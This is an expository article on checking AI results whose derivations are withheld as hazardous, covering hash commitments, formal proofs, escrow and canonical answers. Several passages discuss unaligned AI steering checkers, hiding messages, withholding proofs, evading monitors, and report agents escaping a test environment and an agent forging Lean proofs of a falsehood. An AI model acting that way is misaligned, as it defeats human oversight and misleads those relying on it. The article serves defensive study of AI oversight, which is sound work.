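# Checking AI results whose derivations are withheld for safety reasons

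## What has to be trusted when the derivation is hidden

Some results of artificial intelligence (AI) research are useful to many people, but the reasoning behind them is too dangerous to circulate. Suppose an AI system reports that the cipher protecting a bank's transfers has a practical weakness. The bank can act on that report alone by switching to another cipher, which is expensive. But the reasoning behind the report would show a thief how to attack the cipher and rob any bank still using it. The bank's head of security therefore has to decide whether to pay for the switch without reading the argument for it. People already face such decisions. In December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet but withheld their methods (Anthropic, 2026).

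The sentence about the weakness is the *result*, what the AI delivers for use. A result may also be a theorem, number, design, program or recommendation. The attack is part of the *derivation*, the reasoning, proof, data or construction the AI used to reach the result. The head of security is the *checker*, the one who must decide whether to rely on the result.

### How an honest derivation can be dangerous

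Honesty does not make a derivation safe. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) uses Nick Bostrom's definition of an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A correct attack on the bank's cipher is far more useful to a thief than a mistaken one.

Cryptographers faced this problem long before AI. A team at IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977 and published the whole algorithm, but the reasons for its design stayed secret. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explained that the team had shaped the cipher's internal tables to resist differential cryptanalysis, which finds a key by tracing how differences between pairs of messages travel through the cipher.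 Nobody outside had published this technique, and it worked against many other ciphers. Explaining the tables would have revealed it, so the designers kept quiet after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA). At a National Bureau of Standards workshop in September 1976, when DES was still a proposal, a designer conceded that the tables were not random and said that the criteria coincided with some that were classified.

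Many outsiders suspected a trap door in DES. They could not test the suspicion until around 1990, when Eli Biham and Adi Shamir independently published differential cryptanalysis. Their attack on DES was impractical because it needed the target's own machine to encipher more than 10^14 messages chosen by the attacker. Coppersmith helped to design DES and had a stake in its reputation, but the published attack supports his account that the secrecy had concealed a strength.

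### Why the AI's own assurance is no evidence

The NSA gave a similar assurance about Dual EC, a random number generator for cryptography that became a US standard in 2006. The generator relies on two fixed constants, P and Q, and whoever chose them could keep a secret number linking the two and, after seeing a single output, predict all the later ones. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, trace how the standard came about. When a Microsoft researcher raised the attack with the standards committee, the NSA answered, by one government cryptographer's account, that it had "generated (P,Q) in a secure, classified way". In 2013, press reports on documents Edward Snowden leaked indicated that the agency had planted the weakness. In both cases, outsiders were told that there were good reasons but that they were secret, even though the cipher was strong and the generator had a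 back door.

Economists call an assertion "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing by making it. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) points out that cheap talk stops working once speakers have an incentive to lie, and that listeners then dismiss truthful speakers along with liars. Reputation and the threat of punishment partly solve this problem among people, but it is doubtful how far either constrains an AI whose aims nobody knows.

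An assurance is evidence only if the AI would give it more often for right results than for wrong ones. Suppose an AI tells a bank that a cipher is weak but withholds the derivation. If the AI is unaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with those of the people using it, it may want the bank to act whether or not the cipher is weak, and would then vouch for the result either way. A checker can give the assurance some weight only with independent reasons to think the AI is honest.

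### Who holds the derivation

Often a person or organisation has the full derivation and hides it from everyone else. This *custodian* might be the company that ran the AI or a government agency. Because the document exists, the checker can ask the custodian to deposit it with a third party, reveal parts of it, or show it to experts with security clearance. The checker also takes on a new risk, since the custodian may be careless, be mistaken or have a stake in the outcome. With Dual EC, the body that knew where the constants came from also stood to gain from the back door.

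In other cases no human receives the derivation, because the operators asked the AI for the result alone. They may fear what a hostile and capable system could do with a long text. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a 2010 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned that such a system's valid proof of a famous theorem might also carry a message that manipulates its reader. A later essay, *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, describes a workaround in which the AI passes its proof to a checking program inside a sealed computer. The program outputs a single bit indicating whether it received a correct proof, then discards the proof.

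When the derivation is hidden, nobody can deposit it, sample it or show it to a reviewer, so people have to trust the checking program and the seal around the computer. The question must also be one that someone can state in mathematics, which rules out "is this vaccine safe?" Where no program can check the derivation, people can only test the result. If no pass arrives, the claim may be false, the AI may have failed to find a proof, or it may have found one and withheld it. *Pivotal acts* treats this last possibility as potentially fatal to the whole approach, because an AI that chooses which questions to answer can steer people towards the plan it prefers. The AI could also influence people by varying how long it takes to answer, but a fixed delay prevents this.

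### Error, deceit and correct results that do harm

A wrong result can come from an honest mistake. In 2013 a team at the California Department of Public Health reported a botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not stop. The team withheld the genetic sequence so that nobody could make the toxin before a treatment existed. Two years later the news service CIDRAP reported that federal and University of Wisconsin scientists had blocked the toxin completely with antitoxins already in stock. Their lead author guessed that the Californians had used a weaker product. Pellett, Tepp and colleagues then purified the toxin and confirmed that available antitoxins neutralise it (*Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA*, 2016). Other qualified laboratories were able to find the error because they had received the bacterial strain under restricted conditions and could run the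 test themselves.

Deceit requires an attempt to mislead. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of language models, classes miscalculation, misreading and unsupported inference as ordinary error. It counts withholding as deceptive only when the evidence points to an attempt to create or preserve a materially false impression, so a custodian who openly declines to publish an attack is not deceiving anyone. The difference matters to a checker because ordinary mistakes are not placed to avoid the check. The checker can plant known mistakes, count how many the check misses, and expect it to miss real ones at a similar rate. That rate doesn't apply to a deceiver who knows how the check works, because they will put the flaw somewhere it doesn't cover.

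A correct result can also do harm. The bank's cipher may really be weak, but the AI may have reported the weakness because the obvious replacement has a worse one that only the AI knows about. A valid proof about the old cipher would pass any test of correctness and still lead the bank to switch to a less secure one. Proving a result correct doesn't reveal why the AI reported it rather than another result, or none.

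Christiano's remedy was to leave the AI no choice of answer. A series of yes-or-no questions would identify the shortest proof of a theorem, or the alphabetically first if several were equally short, so that only one answer could qualify. Christiano later noted that the scheme does not work, after readers disputed its assumption that an AI under threat of destruction would always produce a proof when it could. Even a working version would not help where the typical solution to a problem is itself harmful. Still, the idea of removing choice from whoever produces the result is sound, and the history of Dual EC provides an example. In 2004 Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a government workshop, wrote in an email that Q could have been generated by the kind of procedure used for standard public constants, which would have made it much harder for its makers to know the secret number.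 The NSA had rejected the idea, and Johnson was not allowed to discuss it in public.

### Confidence: how far a pass should move belief

Two rates determine what a pass is worth. *Completeness* is the probability that a check passes a true claim honestly presented. *Soundness error* is the highest probability with which a false claim can pass, whatever the party behind it does. The checker starts from prior odds, the odds on the result being right before the check, and multiplies them by a ratio:

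odds after a pass = prior odds × (pass rate of right results ÷ pass rate of wrong results)

If a check passes 99% of right results and 5% of wrong ones, a checker who starts at even odds should be about 95% confident in a result that passes, because the likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.05, or 19.8. If the wrong results are instead built to deceive and pass 60% of the time, the ratio drops to 1.65 and a pass raises confidence only to about 62%. The 5% measures how often honest mistakes pass, while the check's soundness error, which is the highest rate at which any kind of wrong result passes, is at least 60%.

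A checker will rarely know whether a wrong result is deceptive, but can average the pass rates for the two kinds, weighted by how common each is. If one wrong result in five is deceptive, 16% of wrong results pass (four fifths of 5% plus one fifth of 60%).

| Wrong results are | Right results that pass | Wrong results that pass | Belief after a pass, from 50% | Belief after a pass, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
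| honest mistakes | 99% | 5% | 95% | 69% |
| deceptive one time in five | 99% | 16% | 86% | 41% |
| all built to deceive | 99% | 60% | 62% | 15% |
| vouched for by an AI that always vouches | 100% | 100% | 50% | 10% |

Repeating the check helps against mistakes if the repeats are independent. Two passes at the 5% rate would raise a 50% chance that the result is correct to about 99.7%. A flaw designed to escape a fixed test will probably escape it the second time too, so the error rates can't be multiplied unless each run uses new questions that the deceiver could not foresee.

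These percentages are illustrative, but experiments on AI-written research suggest that the gap between them is realistic. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had a language model write papers about experiments that never took place, using tricks such as exaggerated gains and proofs with a hidden gap. Three other models reviewed the papers, with acceptance thresholds that the team had set using 200 real submissions to a leading machine-learning conference. Acceptance rates for the fabricated papers were as high as 82%. Reviewers often flagged an integrity problem and still gave a score high enough for acceptance. The writing model knew nothing about its reviewers and got no feedback, so a deceiver who could study the check might do better still. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cautions that 82% is the highest rate among the configurations tested and describes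 AI reviewers, not the practice of any conference.

Hiding the derivation makes flawed results measurably harder to detect, even when nobody sets out to cheat. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, built sets of AI-run research projects, half of them with a methodological flaw such as test data leaking into training, and asked a language model to find the flawed ones. Working from the finished paper alone, the model cleared about 56% of the sound projects and 53% of the flawed ones, so a project it cleared had about a 51% chance of being sound, compared with 50% before the check. With the logs and code as well, it cleared 70% of the sound projects and 22% of the flawed ones, which raised that chance to about 76%. *Winning Reviews* cites newer figures from Luo and colleagues, with overall accuracy of 53.7% from the paper alone and 81.5% with the working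 materials. The researchers planted some of the flaws, and none came from a system trying to outwit the auditor.

### Leak: how much easier reconstruction becomes

A *leak* is anything a check reveals that makes the hazardous derivation easier to reconstruct. Its size is the effort it saves an attacker, in time, money or skill. If the bank's checker asks to see the attack decipher some sample messages, the time each one takes may reveal something about the method. If knowing those timings cuts the time a competent team needs to find the attack from two years to six months, the check has removed three quarters of the protection. Nobody can measure such figures precisely in advance, but rough estimates are enough to compare checks.

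Lewis and colleagues suggest estimating how hazardous a piece of information is by how much it adds to what is already widely available. The most hazardous piece to release is the missing one that is hardest to obtain, which may be practical skill in a technique rather than a finding. The hazard also depends on the likely attackers. A state laboratory may be able to rediscover a method that a small group never could, so disclosing that method can make little difference to the laboratory but be decisive for the group.

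Some checks reveal the whole secret. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of an AI-designed drug whose molecular structure is secret. A prospective partner can test the drug only with a physical sample, and anyone with a sample can analyse it and recover the structure. A *zero-knowledge proof*, at the other extreme, shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing else about the secret behind it.

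Secrecy also has drawbacks, even when little information leaks. While the California team kept its sequence private, fewer groups could work on a treatment for the toxin, and other scientists eventually had to determine the sequence again.

### The terms and the checks

Chiesa and colleagues call the secret molecule a *witness*, the cryptographers' word for a hidden object whose existence makes a claim true. For the bank, the witness is the working attack. Their drug example also depends on an *oracle*, an outside source needed for the check, here a laboratory test. A *formal proof* is written so that a small program, such as the kernel (core) of the proof-checking system Lean, can check every step. A *commitment* is a short published value that fixes a hidden document without revealing it, so its holder cannot later swap in another. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier questions a prover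 and rarely accepts false claims.

Checking starts with the wording of the claim, because every check tests the claim as written. The custodian can then place the derivation in *escrow*, leaving it with a third party under set rules for opening it. The checker can test the result without seeing the reasoning, or make *spot checks* by opening randomly chosen parts of the derivation. Zero-knowledge proofs, interactive proofs and debate between AI systems require a prover to show that the claim is true. *Cleared reviewers*, experts authorised to see hazardous material under secrecy rules, can rederive the result themselves.

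## Wording the claim, and what the claim itself gives away

"The cipher has a practical weakness" is too vague to check. "Practical" could mean an afternoon on a laptop or a year in a government data centre, and "weakness" could mean that an attacker recovers every key or guesses one key in a million. Someone has to reword the sentence until a test or a proof could settle it. Exact wording makes a pass more useful to the bank, but it also reveals more to a *rival*, meaning anyone who wants to reconstruct the withheld derivation.

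### What would settle the claim

An *existence claim* has the form "there is an object that passes this test", and one such object (a witness) proves it. An example is "there is a program that recovers this cipher's key from a day of intercepted traffic in under an hour". Anyone who has the program can check this by running it, without trusting whoever found it.

A *universal claim*, such as "no exploit exists for this payment server", covers every case. One working exploit refutes it, but a thousand failed attacks don't prove it, because the next attack might succeed.

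A numerical bound can be an existence claim or a universal one, depending on its direction. "Some attack breaks the cipher in at most 2^70 steps" is an existence claim, while "no attack takes fewer than 2^100 steps" is universal. A claim about the exact minimum number of steps combines both, so it is harder to establish than either bound alone. A witness helps only if someone has the computing power to test it. A processor doing a billion steps a second would need about 37,000 years to run a 2^70-step attack, so the checker would need a proof of the running time or a trial on a smaller version of the cipher.

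A physical prediction, such as "this antitoxin neutralises that toxin", needs an oracle, usually a laboratory.

Recommendations combine several claims. "Switch from cipher A to cipher B" depends on an existence claim (there is a practical attack on A), a universal claim (there is no practical attack on B) and a judgement that switching is worthwhile. The head of security should have each one checked separately, because a proof that A can be broken does not show that B is secure.

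*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) argues from the difference between existence claims and universal claims. In logic, a Σ₁ claim says that something passes a test that a program can always finish, and a Π₁ claim says that everything passes such a test. Kang and Kim compare two events of 2026. In July, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment that OpenAI had tested and validated, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an AI, many of them with Lean proofs. Both times, a model proposed candidates and a program tested them. But the defenders in July needed the universal claim that nothing gets out and had only a list of passed tests, while a mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem has a proof needs only one valid proof file.

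Their central result is that however much an AI improves, its failure to find something can't prove that the thing doesn't exist. Suppose a system searches any program for an exploit, gives up at some limit, and answers yes or no. Every yes comes with an exploit, so it is reliable. If only finitely many of the noes were wrong, an engineer could list those exceptions in a table, and the corrected system would sort every program correctly into safe and unsafe. A theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936 rules out the corrected system, so infinitely many of the noes must be wrong. Likewise, when an AI tells the bank that it searched cipher B and found nothing, that answer is better evidence if the AI is more capable, provided it is honest, but it is never a proof.

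The argument supports this asymmetry well but says less about any particular system. Turing's theorem concerns a single procedure for all programs, and a particular program may well have a proof of safety. As Kang and Kim explain, such a proof usually finds a property that holds when the program starts, still holds after every step, and rules out a violation. Strictly, the theorem does not apply to real computers, because a machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, and someone could in principle examine them all. Kang and Kim concede this and reply that nobody could finish the job. That is true, but it is a point about how much computation the check would take, and it does not depend on Turing's theorem.

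They also treat assurance as all or nothing, so a server that has passed a million tests is as unassured as one that has passed a single test. But a bank has to act on odds, and if 3,000 randomly chosen inputs all pass, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about one input in 1,000 fails. That figure is useful for judging the risk of accidental failures, but it is little help against an attacker, who does not choose inputs at random.

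A checker who needs a universal claim can still ask for a proof of it, because "there is a valid proof that this server has no exploit" is an existence claim. A program can check that proof inside a sealed computer, and nobody has to read it. Kang and Kim list four places where the risk then remains:

- The proof checker may have a bug. In 2026 Lean's developers fixed four flaws in its kernel that AI had helped to find, and an OpenAI agent had turned one of them into two separate "proofs" of a falsehood.
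- The axioms may contradict each other. Mathematicians have long experience of the usual ones, and every proof shares this risk.
- The definitions may not mean what people think they mean.
- The mathematical model may not match the system in use. The July tests treated the package registry, a service for downloading software, as a channel for fetching packages, but agents could also make the real one send requests to other servers. A proof about the model would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

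When a derivation is withheld, the definitions and the model deserve most of the checker's attention, because a person can examine both without seeing anything hazardous.

### The statement checked and the statement wanted

Suppose the AI delivers a formal proof of a theorem called "Cipher B is secure", and the file contains these definitions:

- An attack *breaks* a cipher if it recovers every key.
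- A cipher is *secure* if no attack of fewer than 2^100 steps breaks it.

Although each line looks reasonable, an attack that recovers every key except one doesn't "break" the cipher under these definitions, so the theorem could be true of a cipher that fails nearly all its users. The kernel would be right to accept the proof, because it checks only that the theorem follows from the definitions, not that the definitions match what the bank meant by "secure".

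Swapping two phrases can also change what a theorem claims. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses a textbook theorem as an example. For sets of real numbers, the theorem is that a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches a maximum. The faithful version requires the set to contain at least one point, and claims that some point x has a value at least as high as that of every point y. Without the requirement, the theorem is false, because an empty set has no such x. If "some x" and "every y" are swapped, so that for every y there is some x with a value at least as high, the theorem becomes trivial, because x can be y itself. All three versions look plausible on a quick reading. In another case, from *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), a statement meant for both real and complex numbers covered only the complex ones. The omission is small, but it matters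 more once later theorems build on the statement.

This kind of gap can occur even when everyone acts in good faith. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, asked whether this was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm the formal statement. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website collecting Erdős's problems, did so and found the proof correct. But Erdős had posed the problem in two versions, and the AI had solved the easier one, which comes from two fairly obscure 1997 collections. The proof did not appear to bear on the harder version in the original paper. Anyone who took "Erdős problem 124 is solved" to cover the harder version would have been misled, even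 though the proof was correct.

When an AI translates a claim into Lean, it may turn a false claim into a true one, which *FaithformBench* (2026) calls "silent correction". *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts judged the Lean version unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the system fixed it because Lean would not otherwise accept the statement. Its instructions were to keep the student's meaning even when it was wrong. For a checker, silent correction is worse than a translation that makes a true claim false, because a false claim tends to end in a failed proof. After a silent correction, the bank has a valid proof of a claim that nobody made and still relies on the false one.

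### Who should write the statement

People on the checker's side should write and finalise the formal statement before the AI starts work. An AI that writes both the statement and the proof can look for the weakest theorem that still reads like the one the bank wanted. Even an AI that isn't hostile might do this, because training that rewards finished proofs could favour easier statements. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) warns that models may exploit unintended problem specifications even where a formal checker guards against faulty proofs. The custodian is also a poor choice to write the statement if it benefits when the result passes.

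This division of labour reveals little about the attack, because the person writing a statement about a cipher needs only the cipher's published description and a definition of "attack", and never has to see the attack itself.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a test of AI on 68 open conjectures, shows how to run this check. Fifty of the statements came from a public library. An AI pipeline drafted the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one against the original problem. A program called Comparator then rejects the AI's submission unless its theorem and every definition the theorem depends on are identical to those in the trusted copy. This stops an AI from redefining a term to make the claim trivially true. Comparator also rejects extra axioms and replays the whole proof through the kernel. Whoever checks the result still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sealed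 environment that Comparator runs in.

None of this catches a mistake in the trusted copy. For that, *AIProver* (2026) describes a comparison that a reviewer could do by hand. The reviewer goes through the English sentence clause by clause and finds the part of the formal statement that corresponds to each object, assumption, quantifier ("every" or "some") and conclusion. Then the reviewer works backwards, looking for anything in the formal statement that isn't in the English, such as an added assumption or a fixed value where the text covers all values. People tend to skip this reverse pass, though it is the one that would expose a theorem weakened by extra conditions.

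Definitions also need testing on cases with known answers. A definition of security must classify a "cipher" that sends messages unaltered as insecure, and must do the same for a cipher with an attack that finds all keys but one. The second test would have exposed the faulty definition above. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the library from which Adamczewski and Bloom drew, includes such test statements and encourages alternative versions of the same claim. If two people write versions independently and someone proves them equivalent, a mistake made by only one of them is unlikely to remain.

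Claims about simple subject matter are also easier to state correctly. *OEIS Open* (2026) points out that conjectures about integer sequences carry relatively little risk of misstatement because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations rather than objects with long chains of definitions. A claim about the number of steps a specified program takes is therefore safer to formalise than one about "security". Many results that matter in practice cannot be stated so simply, and for those the human review is the weakest part of an otherwise mechanical check.

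### What a bare claim tells a rival

A claim can help a rival even if the custodian never releases any of the derivation. Suppose a rival has ten candidate approaches for attacking a cipher. Each takes one team-year to try, whether it works or fails, and at most one works.

Before any announcement, the rival doesn't know whether the search is worth starting. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one of the ten works. The rival spends ten team-years if none works and an average of 5.5 if one does, so the expected search time is 9.1 team-years. A rival who tried this on many similar ciphers would spend an average of 45.5 team-years per success.

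Once a rival hears from a source it believes that an attack exists, it no longer risks searching for nothing. If the rival's list includes the right approach, finding the attack takes 5.5 team-years on average. Naming the approach cuts this to one team-year.

| What the rival knows | Average team-years per success | Chance of success with one team-year |
|---|---|---|
| There is a 20% chance that one of ten approaches works | 45.5 | 2% |
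| One of the ten works | 5.5 | 10% |
| The attack is cheap, which rules out four of the ten | 3.5 | 17% |
| The attack belongs to a family of three | 2 | 33% |
| Which approach works | 1 | 100% |

In this example, learning that the cipher is weak saves a rival more work than learning the name of the method, but that depends on the starting odds. If experts already thought the cipher was almost certainly weak, confirming it would save little. If the rival's list lacks the right approach, the claim alone could even lead the rival to waste ten team-years, while naming the method would supply the missing idea. Real researchers can also abandon a hopeless approach early, which reduces all the savings.

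A rival with ten teams can try every candidate method at once and finish in a year whether or not the claim names the method, so naming it saves the rival money but no time. AI agents make this kind of parallel search cheaper, so a custodian who withholds the method may delay rivals less than the single-team figures suggest.

### Evidence from 1945 and from software patches

The most famous bare claim of this kind was a demonstration. The Conversation's *How American journalists covered the first use of the atomic bomb* says that using the bomb proved to the world that making one was possible. Until August 1945, a government considering its own programme had to accept that it might spend the money and get no bomb. That uncertainty was a real deterrent, since the American project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the website Atomic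 Archive.

Six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published an official account by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. According to the Nuclear Museum, it described the secret sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford and the basic physics of fission and the chain reaction. In *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein presents the account as a boundary between what the public needed to know for democracy and sound policy and what people risked prison for revealing. Even the title raised secrecy concerns. In a recollection published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, Smyth wrote that the report was to be called "Atomic Bombs", but that the first printed version omitted this simple and revealing title for secrecy.

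The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, but it had spies inside the American project, so the date cannot show how much time the announcement alone saved.

Software gives better measurements of how much a result gives away. When a company fixes a flaw, it publishes a patch, and anyone can compare the program before and after to work out what was wrong. The patch is a result, and the exploit is the hazardous knowledge that a rival wants to rebuild from it. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 100 such pairs of compiled programs, without source code or any description of the flaw. The best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6, found an input that triggered the flaw in 88 cases and built a working exploit in 20. The researchers also ran 20 of the tasks with and without the patch. The exploit rate was 10% (two tasks) without it and 25% (five tasks) with it. The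 sample is small, but the comparison directly measures what the patch gives away.

Attackers are already doing this. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) describes a system that Google's researchers found on an attacker's server in 2026. It monitored popular web applications for security updates, compared the old and new code, wrote an exploit and launched it, with no human involved. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) relays the security firm GreyNoise's account of an attack that began in late August, in which a single operator's agents went from an empty workspace to the first break-in in under four hours, using flaws that had been public for four days.

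Even a vague description of a flaw can be enough for an attacker to exploit it. Willison (2026) reports that Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, shared a patch for a web library for discussion, and within about ten minutes his website was receiving probes for that kind of flaw. He then tested how little information an attacker would need. One AI model refused to help, but DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the exploit in under a minute from a loose description, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec. Refusals by the most careful companies' models therefore offer limited protection. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, reports that GLM 5.3, whose weights anyone can download, built browser exploits at a rate close to that of Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

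Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the average time from a patch to the first attack at minus seven days. This often-quoted figure is not evidence of reconstruction. It is negative because many attackers strike before a patch exists, so they cannot have learned of the flaw from the patch.

It is uncertain how far these speeds carry over to other hazardous results. A patch points to the faulty code, so it reveals far more than a sentence announcing a weakness. Madhavapeddy's flaw also belonged to a familiar type, in which a web server can be tricked into opening files outside its own folder, so a rough description left little to search. A new attack on a cipher may instead need an idea that nobody else has had. Still, outsiders took only 63 days to reproduce the quantum circuits that Google withheld in 2026, so a custodian should not assume that difficult mathematics will delay others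 for years.

### How much to state

The custodian can choose how much the public wording reveals. The table lists the main options from least to most revealing, along with what the bank can still check under each.

| Wording | Example | What a rival gains | What the bank can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise an action | "Move to a newer cipher by June" | A hint, if such advice is unusual | Only the adviser's record |
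| State that a weakness exists | "A cipher that banks use has an affordable attack" | A reason to search | Very little without a target |
| Name the target | "Cipher A has an affordable attack" | The place to search | A demonstration on sample messages |
| Give a rounded bound | "An attack on A takes under 2^80 steps" | Grounds to discard slower methods | A precise claim |
| Give the exact bound | "The attack takes 2^61.3 steps" | A figure for recognising the right method | A more precise claim than the bank needs |

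The order assumes careful drafting. Advice to "stop using cipher A" identifies the target, even if the custodian didn't intend it to. Advice reveals least when organisations often give the same advice for routine reasons, such as a cipher's age. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI stated that weaknesses existed but named no algorithms.

An exact bound can reveal the method behind it. A rival can estimate on paper how many steps each candidate approach would take and pursue the one that comes out at 2^61.3. A rounded bound is safer because many approaches would match it. The bank should therefore ask only whether an attack exists below the threshold at which its decision would change. If it would replace any cipher with an attack under 2^80 steps, a more exact figure would help a rival without changing the bank's decision. The custodian should fix the threshold before anyone knows the answer,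 since a threshold chosen afterwards can reveal the figure it was meant to hide.

Answers that each reveal little can together identify the withheld approach. Four well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one approach among ten, because four answers can distinguish 16 possibilities. If four banks each ask one question and share the answers, they learn as much as one bank that asked all four. The custodian therefore needs a single running record of every answer it has given to anyone, including refusals, because a refusal can reveal as much as a yes.

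A few people at the bank can work with the precise formal statement while customers receive only the advice. This protects the details only as long as those people keep them private, but it avoids weakening the check to make the press release safer.

### Asking for one canonical answer

Precise wording also limits an AI's freedom to choose among correct answers. Suppose 1,024 designs for a replacement cipher all meet the bank's specification. Picking one takes ten yes-or-no choices, and an unaligned AI could use those choices to select a design with a flaw the specification doesn't cover, or to encode a short message.

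A canonical answer removes the choice by adding a rule that only one answer can satisfy. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* describes Christiano's scheme for finding the shortest proof, using a filter that outputs only yes or no. The operator asks whether there is a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until the filter receives a valid proof and outputs yes. The operator then asks whether a proof of that length begins with 0, then whether one begins with 00, building up the proof one digit at a time. This takes about two questions per digit. Christiano says a cleverer method needs only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion digits long, but its last step must let the whole message through, which is safe only if exactly one message can pass.

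This scheme is vulnerable where the answer is no. Each yes is an existence claim, and the filter has seen the proof that supports it. Each no amounts to a universal claim that no such proof exists, supported only by the AI's failure to supply one. An AI that prefers a longer proof can therefore stay silent until the operator reaches the length it wants. Christiano relied on the threat of destruction to prevent this, and that was the part of the scheme that failed. But if anyone later finds a shorter proof, it shows that the answer was not canonical and that the AI either missed the shorter proof or held it back.

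A better rule lets a program check that every rejected candidate fails. Some cryptographic systems need a large prime number, and a hostile designer might pick one with a hidden weakness. If the rule asks for the largest prime below 2^255, the answer is 2^255 − 19, and a program can confirm this by checking that this number is prime and that the 18 numbers between it and 2^255 are not. The designer can then influence the choice only by influencing the rule, so people should write the rule, for the same reason that they should write the statement.

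The same precaution applies to the choice of subject. If the bank asks only for "a weakness", the AI decides which cipher comes under suspicion. If the bank asks the same question about each of the five ciphers it could use, the AI can no longer draw attention to A while nobody thinks to ask about B. The AI can still keep quiet about B, so the bank should treat that silence as an unanswered question. Adamczewski and Bloom's test accepts a proof of either the conjecture or its negation, and an AI that supplies neither has settled nothing. The bank should likewise require a proof before it records cipher B as safe.

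## Fixing the derivation in escrow before any check

Once the claim's wording is final, the bank can ask about the derivation behind it. Suppose the custodian says the attack on cipher A fills 100 pages, and a reviewer asks for page 40. If nobody has fixed the document beforehand, the custodian can write a new page 40 to suit the question, and an AI can do it in seconds. The reviewer would learn only that the custodian can produce one plausible page on demand. The custodian should therefore fix the whole derivation before anyone chooses what to test, and the people choosing should keep their questions secret until then.

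Publishing a commitment stops the custodian from changing the document, but the custodian could still lose it to avoid difficult questions. Leaving a copy with a third party prevents this.

### How a hash commitment works

A cryptographic hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, such as 256 bits. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different value. A custodian can make a commitment with one as follows:

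1. Save the final document as a single file.
2. Draw a *salt*, a string of 256 random bits.
3. Compute c = H(salt ‖ document), where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the document follows the salt.
4. Publish c where other people will copy and date it, such as a newspaper or several public logs, and keep the salt secret with the document.
5. To open the commitment later, release the document and the salt, so that anyone can recompute c and compare.

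The commitment is *binding* if the custodian cannot open it to a different document. A dishonest custodian would prepare two documents with the same hash before publishing the hash, then decide later which one to show. Finding such a pair takes about 2^(n/2) attempts for an n-bit hash, or 2^128 for a 256-bit hash, which is far beyond any computer.

The commitment is *hiding* if outsiders can learn nothing about the document from c. The salt is needed because anyone can hash a guess and compare the result with c. Suppose the document is the single sentence "The attack takes 2^61.3 steps", and a rival knows everything except the number. If the exponent is between 40.0 and 100.0, to one decimal place, there are only 601 possible sentences, and a laptop can hash them all in under a second. Without the salt, the rival could therefore recover the exact number from the hash, even if the custodian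 had kept it out of the press release. With the salt, the rival would also have to guess 256 random bits.

Anthropic has used hash commitments for thousands of withheld results. In April 2026 it announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead published hashes of some of the reports and exploits in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party. Anthropic opened a public dashboard in May and reported that its ledger held 7,349 hashes by November 2 (Anthropic, 2026).

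Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the fields that go into each hash, and a salt is not among them. This matters most for short documents. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-GSDN3H7W · opensc* (2026) concerns a flaw in the smart-card software OpenSC, and the document behind the hash contains little more than one sentence and the name of a function. An eight-character identifier, which stays hidden until the opening, and a creation time recorded to the second make the document harder to guess. If the identifier is random, it has more than a trillion possible values. A rival who guessed the exact wording and the day of creation would still have about 10^17 combinations to try, which would take about three years at a billion guesses a second, or a day with a thousand such machines. That is decent protection for a minor bug, but a proper salt would be easy to add and would rule out the attack.

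### Opening one page without the rest

With a single hash of the whole document, the custodian can open only everything or nothing. A *Merkle tree* lets the custodian open part of the document. For a document of four pages, the custodian hashes each page with its own salt to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. The custodian then hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, h3 and h4 together to get h34, and h12 and h34 together to get a single value, the root. The custodian publishes only the root.

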